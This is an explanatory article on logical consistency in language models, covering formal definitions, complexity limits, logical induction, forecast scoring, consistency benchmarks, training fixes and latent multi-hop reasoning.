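# Could a breakthrough give AI systems internal logical structure, and how have forecasts of such near-term leaps fared?

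## What is meant by internal logical structure?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has internal logical structure if mechanisms inside it apply rules of inference in the same way whatever the subject or wording. Researchers became interested in this because of failures like those of Macaw, a question-answering model that Eric Mitchell and colleagues tested in 2022. Macaw answered Yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but No to "Does a magpie have wings?" *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), cites this as a typical contradiction.

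Macaw is an old model, and its successors do far harder things. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude's help, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Yet *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) still found models that answered a question correctly and then gave a conflicting answer to a logically equivalent rewording. People disagree about whether a new design or a new way of training could remove such contradictions. Many have tied their position to a prediction, either that the breakthrough is close or that this kind of system will never reason properly. Those predictions can test the arguments, provided that both the predictions and the phrase "internal logical structure"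 are precise enough to check.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm runs the network on a great deal of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure includes no explicit rules of logic. Cheng and colleagues add that the text is poor material for learning logic, because people seldom write out their deductions in full.

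A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. The input goes through a fixed number of layers, the same for an easy question as for a hard one. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before it. To produce a sentence, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

When a model answers Yes or No immediately, it has to combine "magpies are birds" with "birds have wings" within a single forward pass, if it combines them at all. Researchers use the term latent reasoning for reasoning that happens in the network's internal activity, without written steps. A model can instead write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each written line becomes input to later passes, so the model can build on its earlier steps. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before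 answering.

### Consistency and closure

A model is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. Let p, q and r stand for statements, ¬p for "not p", and p → q for "if p, then q". The sign ⊨ means "entails", so the statement on its right is true whenever everything on its left is true. A model accepts a statement when it answers Yes to it and rejects it when it answers No.

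| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation consistency | (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ ¬(p ∧ ¬p): exactly one of the two holds | An albatross is an organism, or it is not; never both |
| Implication consistency | p → q, p ⊨ q | All iron is metal and this is iron, so this is metal |
| Consistency under contraposition | p → q ⊨ ¬q → ¬p | All iron is metal, so whatever is not metal is not iron |
| Transitivity consistency | p → q, q → r ⊨ p → r | Sparrows are birds and birds have feet, so sparrows have feet |
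| Entailment closure | If a model accepts p₁, …, pₙ, and p₁, …, pₙ ⊨ q, then it accepts q | Metals conduct electricity, iron is a metal and nails are iron, so nails conduct electricity |

Definitions vary little between authors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for instance, also treats negation and implication as constraints that the answers to several queries must satisfy jointly. Cheng and colleagues report failures of this kind in real models. LLaMA-2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not, and Macaw failed on the sparrow's feet just as it had on the magpie's wings.

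Consistency is a property of a whole set of answers. Macaw's three answers about magpies conflict only when all three are taken together, so a tester who compared them in pairs would find nothing wrong. The work of checking triples grows with the cube of the number of statements, so a thousand statements produce on the order of a billion combinations. The wording of the test also matters. "Birds fly" is true in ordinary usage, and a model can accept it, accept that a penguin is a bird, and still correctly deny that penguins fly. Transitivity would rule out that combination only if the statement were "all birds fly".

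Entailment closure requires more than consistency. If Macaw had answered "I don't know" about the magpie's wings, its answers could all have been true together, but it would have failed to accept a claim that followed from its other answers. Neither property requires the answers to be true. A model that accepted that magpies are fish and that no fish has wings could consistently deny that magpies have wings.

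A common consistency score is the share of relevant constraints that a model does not violate. A constraint such as "whatever is a bird has wings" is relevant if the model accepts the premise that a particular thing is a bird, and the model violates it by rejecting the conclusion that the same thing has wings. If a test has 400 constraints, and a model accepts the premise in 250 of them and rejects the conclusion in 20 of those, its violation rate is 20/250, or 0.08, and its consistency score is 0.92. A model that answered No to everything would accept no premises and violate nothing, so the score means little without a measure of accuracy.

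Language models output probabilities, so the same rules also have a graded form. Negation becomes P(p) + P(¬p) = 1. Entailment becomes P(q) ≥ P(p) whenever p entails q, so a model that gives 95% to "this is a magpie" must give at least 95% to "this is a bird". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) applies tests of this kind to negation, implication and transitivity, and reports that larger models are not always more consistent.

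The graded rule becomes weaker as the number of premises grows. If a model assigns 90% to "magpies are birds" and 90% to "all birds have wings", the chance that at least one of these is false is at most 10% + 10%, so the model must assign at least 80% to "magpies have wings". With twenty premises at 95% each, the same calculation gives a lower bound of zero. A reasoner can therefore be nearly sure of every premise in a long argument and still doubt the conclusion without breaking any law of probability. This makes strict closure a questionable requirement unless the premises are certain.

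### Three claims under one name

Internal logical structure can mean that a model's answers are consistent, that a rule-like mechanism inside the network produces them, or that the system's design guarantees their consistency. Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone who can question a model can test whether its answers are consistent. To establish a mechanism, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity and intervene on it. A guarantee needs a proof about the design that covers every permitted input, including untested ones.

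Consistent answers do not show how a system produced them. For any finite test, a programmer could store a consistent set of answers in a lookup table, which would score perfectly without performing any inference. A network could correctly answer that magpies have wings in much the same way if "magpies have wings" appeared often enough in its training text.

Cheng and colleagues describe two real systems that produce consistent answers without changing the network. BeliefBank stores a model's answers, uses a constraint solver to flip those that conflict strongly with the rest, and feeds the corrected answers back as context for later questions. ConCoRD, which came from the team that tested Macaw, collects several candidate answers to each question, estimates which pairs contradict each other, and uses a solver to choose the best combination.

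In both cases the solver handles a MaxSAT problem, which means it takes weighted constraints and finds the assignment of true and false that satisfies the greatest total weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts a weight of 0.95 on "magpies are birds", 0.90 on "birds have wings" and 0.60 on "magpies have no wings". These can't all be true, so the solver drops the last, which has the lowest weight, and the system now answers that magpies have wings. The logic is entirely in the solver. If the model had given the lowest weight to "magpies are birds", the same solver would have dropped that instead, and the result would have been consistent but wrong.

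Training on logical constraints changes the network, but does not show how it reaches its answers. Akari Asai and Hannaneh Hajishirzi (2020) took pairs of training questions, such as whether a tsunami makes wood moister and whether moister wood means more weathering, and added the combined question and its answer to the data. A model trained this way contradicts itself less, but it may have learned either a general rule of transitivity or more individual conclusions. Questions about invented words and made-up categories help distinguish these possibilities because no stored fact can supply the answer, though success on them still does not show which mechanism the model used.

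Contradictory answers also don't prove that a network lacks internal logical structure. It could contain a sound mechanism for chaining two facts and still contradict itself if one phrasing of a question brought up the fact that birds have wings and another did not. Chain of thought further complicates the inference, because a model that writes "magpies are birds, birds have wings, so yes" may be applying the rule through its own text over many forward passes, without being able to do so in one.

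Guarantees by design exist today, but they cover only part of a system. In one common arrangement, a language model translates a question into formal logic, and a separate solver derives the answer. The solver's conclusions follow from the formulas it receives, but nothing guarantees that the translation is correct. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. The solver returns "uncertain" on whether Harry gains knowledge, because the translation left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book.

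### What no reasoner can have

Some forms of logical perfection are impossible for any system. A set of statements built from n basic claims, each true or false, is consistent if some assignment of truth values to those claims makes every statement true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem. Entailment reduces to the same problem, since premises entail q exactly when the premises together with ¬q have no satisfying assignment.

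Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ assignments, which is 1,024 for ten claims and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a faster method from 1985 for 3-SAT, the version in which each clause involves at most three claims. Its running time grows as 1.618ⁿ, which is still about 8 × 10²⁰ for a hundred claims. Nobody knows a method whose running time grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Finding one would show that P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and Basu and Sabin reported that the question was still open on 28 November 2026.

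AI has recently moved this boundary, at least in theory. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs time exponential in n, but OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The practical obstacle remains. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input any computer could hold.

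No algorithm can settle every question of entailment in first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists". Alan Turing proved that no general algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary computer program eventually halts. One can write a program's workings as first-order premises that entail "this program halts" exactly when it does halt, so an algorithm that settled every question of first-order entailment would also settle halting. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

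These results concern the worst case, so they do not excuse failure on the magpie example. A computer can follow the two links from "magpie" to "bird" to "wings" in almost no time, and the same is true of much longer chains of this form. The theorems rule out an unrestricted guarantee of consistency and closure. A believable guarantee has to specify a limited language, a bound on the number of steps, or a tolerance for error.

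### An ideal that a limited reasoner can approach

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of π to show that probability does not solve the problem. Let q be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Anyone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give q a probability of about 10%. But if q is true, it is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 entails it. The rule that P(q) ≥ P(p) whenever p entails q then requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of q as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that always obeyed the rule would have to know every mathematical truth at once, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

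Garrabrant and colleagues propose a replacement that treats beliefs as prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets prices for the shares, and a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds proven sentences to a list. Traders, which are computer programs that run in polynomial time, buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit over time while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

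The criterion limits how a reasoner can price two sentences that cannot both be true. Suppose one sentence is that a certain program outputs 0 on input 7, the other is that it outputs 1, and the reasoner prices each at 70 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.40. At most one sentence is true, so the trader pays out at most a dollar and keeps at least 40 cents. If the reasoner made the same mistake on input 8, input 9 and so on, the trader's profit would grow without limit. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must therefore learn to price such pairs at no more than a dollar in total, before anyone has run the program.

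If shares paid out only on proof, then for a sentence p that nobody can ever prove or refute, neither p nor ¬p would ever pay anything. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market instead values holdings by every assignment of truth values that is still propositionally consistent with what the prover has established. One share of p and one of ¬p are together worth a dollar in every such assignment, which keeps P(p) + P(¬p) at 1.

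Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Roughly, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader has nothing to gain. Over time the prices settle, because traders could profit from a price that kept swinging by buying low and selling high. In the limit the prices are fully coherent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, emphasizes that a logical inductor can recognize likely theorems before its theorem prover proves them. Given a series of theorems that some fast procedure can generate, it learns to assign each new one a high probability long before a proof arrives. It can also predict halting, within limits. It learns to assign a high probability to halting for programs in an easily generated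 series that all halt, and a low probability to programs that never halt doing so within any reasonable time.

Even logical inductors have only twelve of the seventeen features of good reasoning that the 2016 paper collects from earlier authors, and no reasoner could have them all. One missing feature is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all of its instances. No computable method can combine this with coherence in the limit. The inventors of the algorithm call it "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, and its good properties arrive only eventually, with poor bounds on how soon.

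Logical induction is still a useful standard for language models because it separates excusable errors from inexcusable ones. Good reasoning is compatible with contradictions that only an enormous computation could expose, but not with those that a simple procedure can find again and again, such as picking a kind of bird and then asking about its wings. However, the criterion doesn't set a passing score for a particular model, because it allows any finite number of mistakes.

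### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. Much of what experts say about the future lacks at least one of these. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, but declined to guess whether a proof would come the next day or in a year. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof "is not far", a remark that Basu and Sabin quote. That remark is about timing but gives no date or probability, and no outcome could show it to be wrong.

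Predictions about logical structure are also hard to judge because the phrase covers three different claims. "AI will have real logical structure by 2028" could come true in one sense and fail in the other two. A scorable version might be "By 31 December 2028, a publicly available model will score at least 0.99 for consistency on a named test, run by someone other than the model's developer, with no outside solver and no chain of thought." Without the last two conditions, a developer could meet the target by attaching something like ConCoRD to an unchanged network.

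Suppose that a forecaster gives this event a probability of 0.7. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

If a model meets the conditions in time, the forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Because the error is squared, overconfidence worsens the expected score. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.95 gives 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025, or about 0.27. A single result is weak evidence of skill, since a rash forecast can be lucky, so researchers average the score over many questions.

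## How consistent are current models?

To test consistency, researchers start with one question, derive variants that are equivalent to it or follow from it, and ask a model each one separately so that it can't copy its earlier answers. They then score the whole family of questions together. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, by Alexander Gu and Alan Chen, introduced CRTBench in July 2026, with 350 families of five questions. Gu and Chen ran it on five models, two of them at two settings.

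### One family, worked through

In one of the families, every version includes the premise "It is raining", and the model must answer Yes, No or "Cannot be determined".

| Version | Other premise | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, then the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
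| Double negation | As in the base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | As in the base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive | As in the base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The base version takes one step of inference. The contrapositive version contains the same information, but the model has to reason backwards from "if the ground were not wet, it would not be raining" and "it is raining" to "the ground is wet." The passive version is a control that changes the wording but barely changes the logic, so a model that fails it is probably sensitive to phrasing in general.

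Base accuracy is the share of base questions that a model answers correctly. Family consistency is the share of families in which it answers all five questions correctly. Suppose a model answers Yes, No, Yes, No and Yes to the questions in the table. It gets four of the five right, including the base question, but it fails the family because its second answer contradicts the others.

This score is stricter than a test of logical consistency alone, since a model that got all five questions wrong would fail the family even if its answers agreed with each other. The difference seldom matters on CRTBench because the models rarely get the base question wrong.

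### Which rewordings cause failures

The table gives the main results in percent. "High effort" means the model wrote a long chain of thought before answering. The last three columns show how often its answers stayed consistent under each kind of rewording.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
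| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered almost every base question correctly but still failed about two in five families. It had the most trouble with contrapositives, and the passive control barely affected it, so the logical change caused its failures. Gu and Chen draw that conclusion more generally, but it fits some of the other models less well. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about as much trouble with the passive as with the contrapositive.

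The double negations are weaker evidence than the contrapositives, because negated questions are ambiguous in ordinary English. "Is it not the case that you were there?" usually means "You were there, weren't you?" Read the same way, the double-negation question about the rain suggests that the ground is not wet, and the right reply is No. The capital letters favour the literal meaning, but a model trained on ordinary text has seen many examples of the other usage. The contrapositive question in the rain family does not have this ambiguity, since it ends with the same plain "Is the ground wet?" as the base.

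More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points. GPT-5.4's overall consistency stayed at 86.6%, but its consistency rose from 50% to 94% on families with stacked negations and fell from 92% to 20% on families about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). Without the quantifier families, high effort raised GPT-5.4's consistency from 85.7% to 97.7%.

The collapse on quantifiers came from excessive caution. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Some of this caution might be defensible. In first-order logic, "all unicorns have horns" is true because there are no unicorns, so it does not entail that some unicorn has a horn. If any of the questions move from "all" to "some", a careful logician might also decline to answer them. But this can't be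 the whole explanation, because the model abstained on 24 of the 50 base questions and on 38 of their 50 double negations, which are logically equivalent to them.

Telling the models to think step by step had much less effect than the effort setting. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 60.3% to 61.7%, well within the margin of error of about five points, and GPT-5.4's score did not change.

### How accuracy and consistency come apart

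Random errors would explain much of the gap between a model's accuracy on individual questions and its consistency across families of questions. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini answered roughly 90% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If its errors fell at random, it would get all five questions in a family right with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, close to the 60.3% that Gu and Chen measured. If the same number of errors had been concentrated in as few families as possible, the model would have been consistent on about 90% of families. Instead, most of the inconsistent families contained only one error.

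If a model worked out what the premises entail before dealing with the wording of the question, misunderstanding a premise would tend to make all five answers in a family wrong. Scattered errors suggest that the wording affects whether the model reaches the answer at all, though the model could still have a sound internal mechanism that only some phrasings trigger.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of related questions covering formal and commonsense reasoning. A typical failure is to affirm a conditional but deny its contrapositive. Of the eighteen models tested, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the reasoning model o3, GPT-4.1 did best, with 83.0% accuracy on single questions but only 46.7% consistency on sets. The sets contain 3.9 questions on average. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, independent errors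 at 83% accuracy would give about 49% consistency. In that case, the 36-point gap between GPT-4.1's accuracy and its consistency is about what its error rate alone would predict.

We should therefore expect a gap between accuracy and consistency in any model that makes scattered mistakes. The gap would close if the model stopped making mistakes or if its mistakes became systematic, but only the first would be an improvement.

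### Harder problems and stranger wordings

o4-mini was nearly perfect on CRTBench, but it did far worse when the underlying problems were harder. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, took problems from three existing logic benchmarks, each with some premises and a conclusion that the model must label True, False or Unknown. They applied one of twenty meaning-preserving rewrites to a formal version of each problem and had a language model translate the result back into English. A contradiction is a pair in which the model labels the original and the rewrite differently. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answer to find a fault.

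Across 3,091 pairs, the contradiction rate ranged from 21% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with o4-mini at 22% and GPT-5.2 at 27%. Starting accuracy helps explain the difference from CRTBench. o4-mini answered 98.6% of CRTBench's base questions correctly, but only 69% of the original problems in this test, and a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to change it when the wording changes. Consistency therefore depends partly on the problems, and a model's contradiction rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test is.

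Renaming things caused contradictions in 33% of pairs, while reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises caused them in 16%. In one case, a model accepted a conclusion about text-summarization software, then switched to Unknown when the Zhou team replaced the meaningful terms with abstract symbols. The premises still entailed the conclusion, so the model must have been relying partly on the words themselves. Renaming is close to a direct test of whether a model applies rules "whatever the subject", and all six models did badly on it.

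Changes to the conclusion also caused contradictions in about a third of pairs, but some of those wordings are very odd. One rewrite adds "or five times five equals one" to "TikTok has chat features or video features". Because the added clause is false, the two sentences are logically equivalent. In conversation, though, people assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something, and a model that has learned this assumption may treat the extra clause as a trick.

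To check for faulty translations, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the contradictions. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed that four of these were mistranslations. Another error came from misreading a model's output, bringing the false-alarm rate to about 1.4%. The true rate could be higher, since the reviewers examined only the flagged cases. The check also tested whether a rewrite kept its formal meaning, but not whether an ordinary reader would find it natural.

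Random variation may account for some of the rest. Most models can run at a setting that always picks the most probable token, but the two reasoning models in this study, o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, don't allow it, so they might sometimes give different answers to an identical question. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that, across four models, changing surface features of the configuration between related questions roughly doubled the rate of contradictions compared with keeping it fixed, so about half of the contradictions with changed configurations would have occurred anyway.

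A contradiction rate can also rise while a model improves. Every pair in the *LGMT* data falls into one of three groups:

| DeepSeek Reasoner | Both answers right | Answers conflict | Same wrong answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 49.9% | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Asked to reason step by step | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

Asking for written reasoning halved the share of pairs in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Some of those pairs became fully right, while others apparently became half right, which counts as a contradiction. Judged by the middle column alone, reasoning would seem to have made the model worse. With worked examples added to the prompt, the model got 69.8% of pairs fully right and contradicted itself on 20.5%, so the two measures can also improve together.

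### Closure and the search for contradictions

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes ECF-Bench, a test of entailment closure. Testers ask a model about a set of premises in separate queries and count a failure when it affirms them all but denies a conclusion that follows from them. The benchmark has 3,200 such groups of questions, and the Z3 solver certified the labels. Seven models failed between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the depth and form of the reasoning.

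The strongest models in that group include GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the range is weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that the researchers cut GPT-4's failure rate from 18.7% to 9.1% by combining several answers and repeating the premises in the final question. A model that succeeds once the premises are repeated can draw the inference, so part of the problem is retrieving relevant facts that the question doesn't mention. But repeating the premises also makes the test easier, because the final question is no longer independent of the earlier ones.

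*LogiConBench* (Chen et al., 2026) tests whether models can judge the consistency of sets of two to five statements, generated from a graph of logical relations. In the easier version, the model has to decide whether a given assignment of true and false to the statements leads to a contradiction. GPT-5 and the other leading models mostly scored between 85% and 95%. In the harder version, the model has to list every consistent assignment. GPT-5 did best of fourteen models, but its list was complete and correct only 34% of the time on average, even with worked examples in the prompt.

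The 34% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 contradicts itself. The task measures systematic search through other people's statements, whereas the benchmarks above compare a model's own answers. Five statements have 32 possible truth assignments, and leaving out one consistent assignment makes the whole list wrong. Output format also lowered some scores. Grok 4 Fast, for example, often returned lists that the scoring program could not read. A worked example in the version submitted for peer review also contains a mistake. Its three statements are "p or not u", "p", and "s and not p". The example counts false, true, false as a consistent assignment, although "p or not u" can't be false when p is true. It also rejects true, false, false, which is consistent because p, u and s can all be false. If the same mistake affected the benchmark's labels, some right answers would have counted as wrong.

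Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast scored above 95% on earlier consistency datasets, including BeliefBank, which consists of simple facts about kinds of things. Leading models therefore rarely make errors like Macaw's. The remaining contradictions mostly appear with harder problems, awkward negations and unfamiliar terms. However, *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* reports that even o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were not fully consistent when comparing points on a line or reasoning about a family tree.

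All these benchmarks predate the newest systems. CRTBench covers GPT-5.4 as of April 2026, and the others cover models only up to about that date or earlier. By early December 2026, no consistency results had been found for any model released since September. The tests also give little reason to assume that newer models are more consistent, since o4-mini beat GPT-5.4 on CRTBench and GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5.2 on ConsistencyBench.

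### Attempts to train consistency in

If models contradict themselves because their training data contains contradictions, cleaner data should help. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to comparisons, such as which of two summaries is more coherent. They measured three properties. Transitivity means a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Commutativity means it makes the same choice whichever item comes first in the prompt. Negation invariance means it reverses its answer when asked which item is worse.

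The transitivity test took groups of five items and checked whether the model's preferences formed a cycle. Five items make ten pairs and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of preference, of which only 5! = 120 contain no cycles. Random answers would therefore pass about 12% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed 95% of the time on summaries, but scored only 60% on commutativity and 51% on negation. The low commutativity score may partly explain the high transitivity score, because a model that always chose whichever item came first would look perfectly transitive if the tester always presented the items in the same order.

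These small models often became less consistent when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Llama-3-8B's transitivity on summaries, for example, fell from 91% to 65%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text lets the model's standard shift from one comparison to the next.

Their training method starts from human preferences, which are sparse and sometimes circular. An algorithm estimates the ranking that best fits them, then generates every comparison the ranking implies. If annotators preferred A to B and B to C but never compared A with C, the ranking A, B, C adds a preference for A over C. If another annotator had preferred C to A, the estimated ranking could still place A above C, overriding that judgment. Models trained on the expanded data became more consistent and matched human preferences as closely as before. They also worked better inside a sorting algorithm, which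 uses earlier comparisons to skip later ones.

This gain is real but narrow. The model learns from the training data to order items coherently, but none of the data concern what follows from a set of premises. The title of the later version, *Aligning with Logic*, accordingly uses the phrase "logical preference consistency".

Later work moved closer to inference. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* combines facts from large databases using "not", "and" and "or", then trains models on the resulting questions to reduce their contradictions. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models Through Chain of Guidance* uses a multistep prompt to produce consistent answers to reworded questions. Training models on those answers more than doubled their consistency across paraphrases, where a model only has to recognize that the questions are the same.

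In *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, Yadla goes further and trains on the network's internal activity. An automated pipeline generates pairs of prompts that are logically equivalent but differ in structure, and the model is penalized if its internal representations of the two differ. This is closer to building in logical structure than training on answers alone. However, a network could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore small differences in wording, and so lose distinctions that matter, such as the one between "all birds fly" and "not all birds fly".

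Software can also repair contradictions without retraining. The method proposed with ConsistencyBench looks for conflicting answers from a model and revises them. Across 17 models, it raised consistency by an average of 6.6 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. Other systems, like BeliefBank and ConCoRD, use a solver to make a model's answers consistent. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, extract a model's commitments from its answers to related questions and use a solver to check whether they can all be true together. *LogicVault* describes a similar system that keeps a running record of what a model has asserted.

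The most informative training experiment would leave some kinds of rewording out of the data. If a model trained on contrapositives and renamed terms also improved on stacked negations, which were left out of its training, it would have learned something more general than a list of equivalent phrasings.

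## How much reasoning happens inside the network?

A model that gives consistent answers may have inferred them or remembered them. To tell which, researchers ask n-hop questions, which require chaining n separately learned facts, and make the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt gives this example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts connect Tesla with radon, so a model that answers correctly has probably gone from Tesla to 86 to radon internally.

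*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) puts this in symbols. If r₀ takes a person to their age at death, and r₁ takes a number to the element with that atomic number, the answer is r₁(r₀(Tesla)). The intermediate result, 86, is the bridge entity. "Does a magpie have wings?" has much the same form, with "bird" as the bridge, but its answer is much easier to memorize.

### How memory can pass for reasoning

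Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and it answers "the United States". It may have recalled that she was born in 1984 and then that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. It could also have associated Johansson with the United States, since she is American and many documents mention both. Even a blind guess might be right, because the United States has hosted the Games several times.

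Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that blocks such shortcuts. They dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions a model could guess. They measured latent composability, roughly how often a model that knows the separate facts also combines them. The best models reached 80% when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Models did far better when they could write out their reasoning.

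That gap counts against internal logical structure in the strict sense. Chaining two facts is the same operation whether the bridge is a country or a year, so a mechanism that worked the same way for every subject should handle both. Such a mechanism might still exist but often not receive its input. Yang and colleagues found some support for this possibility. Inside the networks, a representation of the bridge formed more often for the kinds of question that models answered well.

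*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which a network retrieved the correct bridge entity, but its higher layers often failed to use it. A wrong answer can therefore come from a failure at either hop, even when the model knows both facts.

### Facts learned in isolation

Nobody can check every document in a large model's training data, so a test with real facts can make shortcuts unlikely but can't exclude them. Balesni and colleagues, whose work Greenblatt builds on, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They fine-tuned, or further trained, several finished models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models learned the facts separately and then had to combine them.

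The models recalled the individual facts perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the network stored the facts in the wrong order. If the second fact is stored in an early layer, the computation has already passed that layer by the time the network finds the link between the two facts. The researchers tried to force the right order across layers and, separately, trained the models to find the link internally, but neither helped.

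Models could combine two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document, though they may only have learned to associate the names in it. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training, but with an average accuracy of only around 20%. This is better evidence of reasoning, because no earlier text could have contained the conclusion.

So models can compose facts internally, but a model that has learned two facts can't always compose them. Balesni and colleagues had no firm explanation for the difference, but one possibility they suggested was that a bridge has to occur in many facts, both as an answer and as a subject. Texas, for example, is the answer to questions about which state Dallas is in and the subject of questions about its capital and governor. An invented person who appears in only two facts has few such connections.

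### Two, three and four hops

Greenblatt returned to natural facts, with a dataset designed to make shortcuts hard. One of its 3-hop questions goes from the age at which Alexander Pushkin died (37) to the 37th state to join the US (Nebraska) to that state's flower (the goldenrod). Templates like this combine unrelated subjects, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so common a description of Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, leaving the question with one hop fewer than it seems to have.

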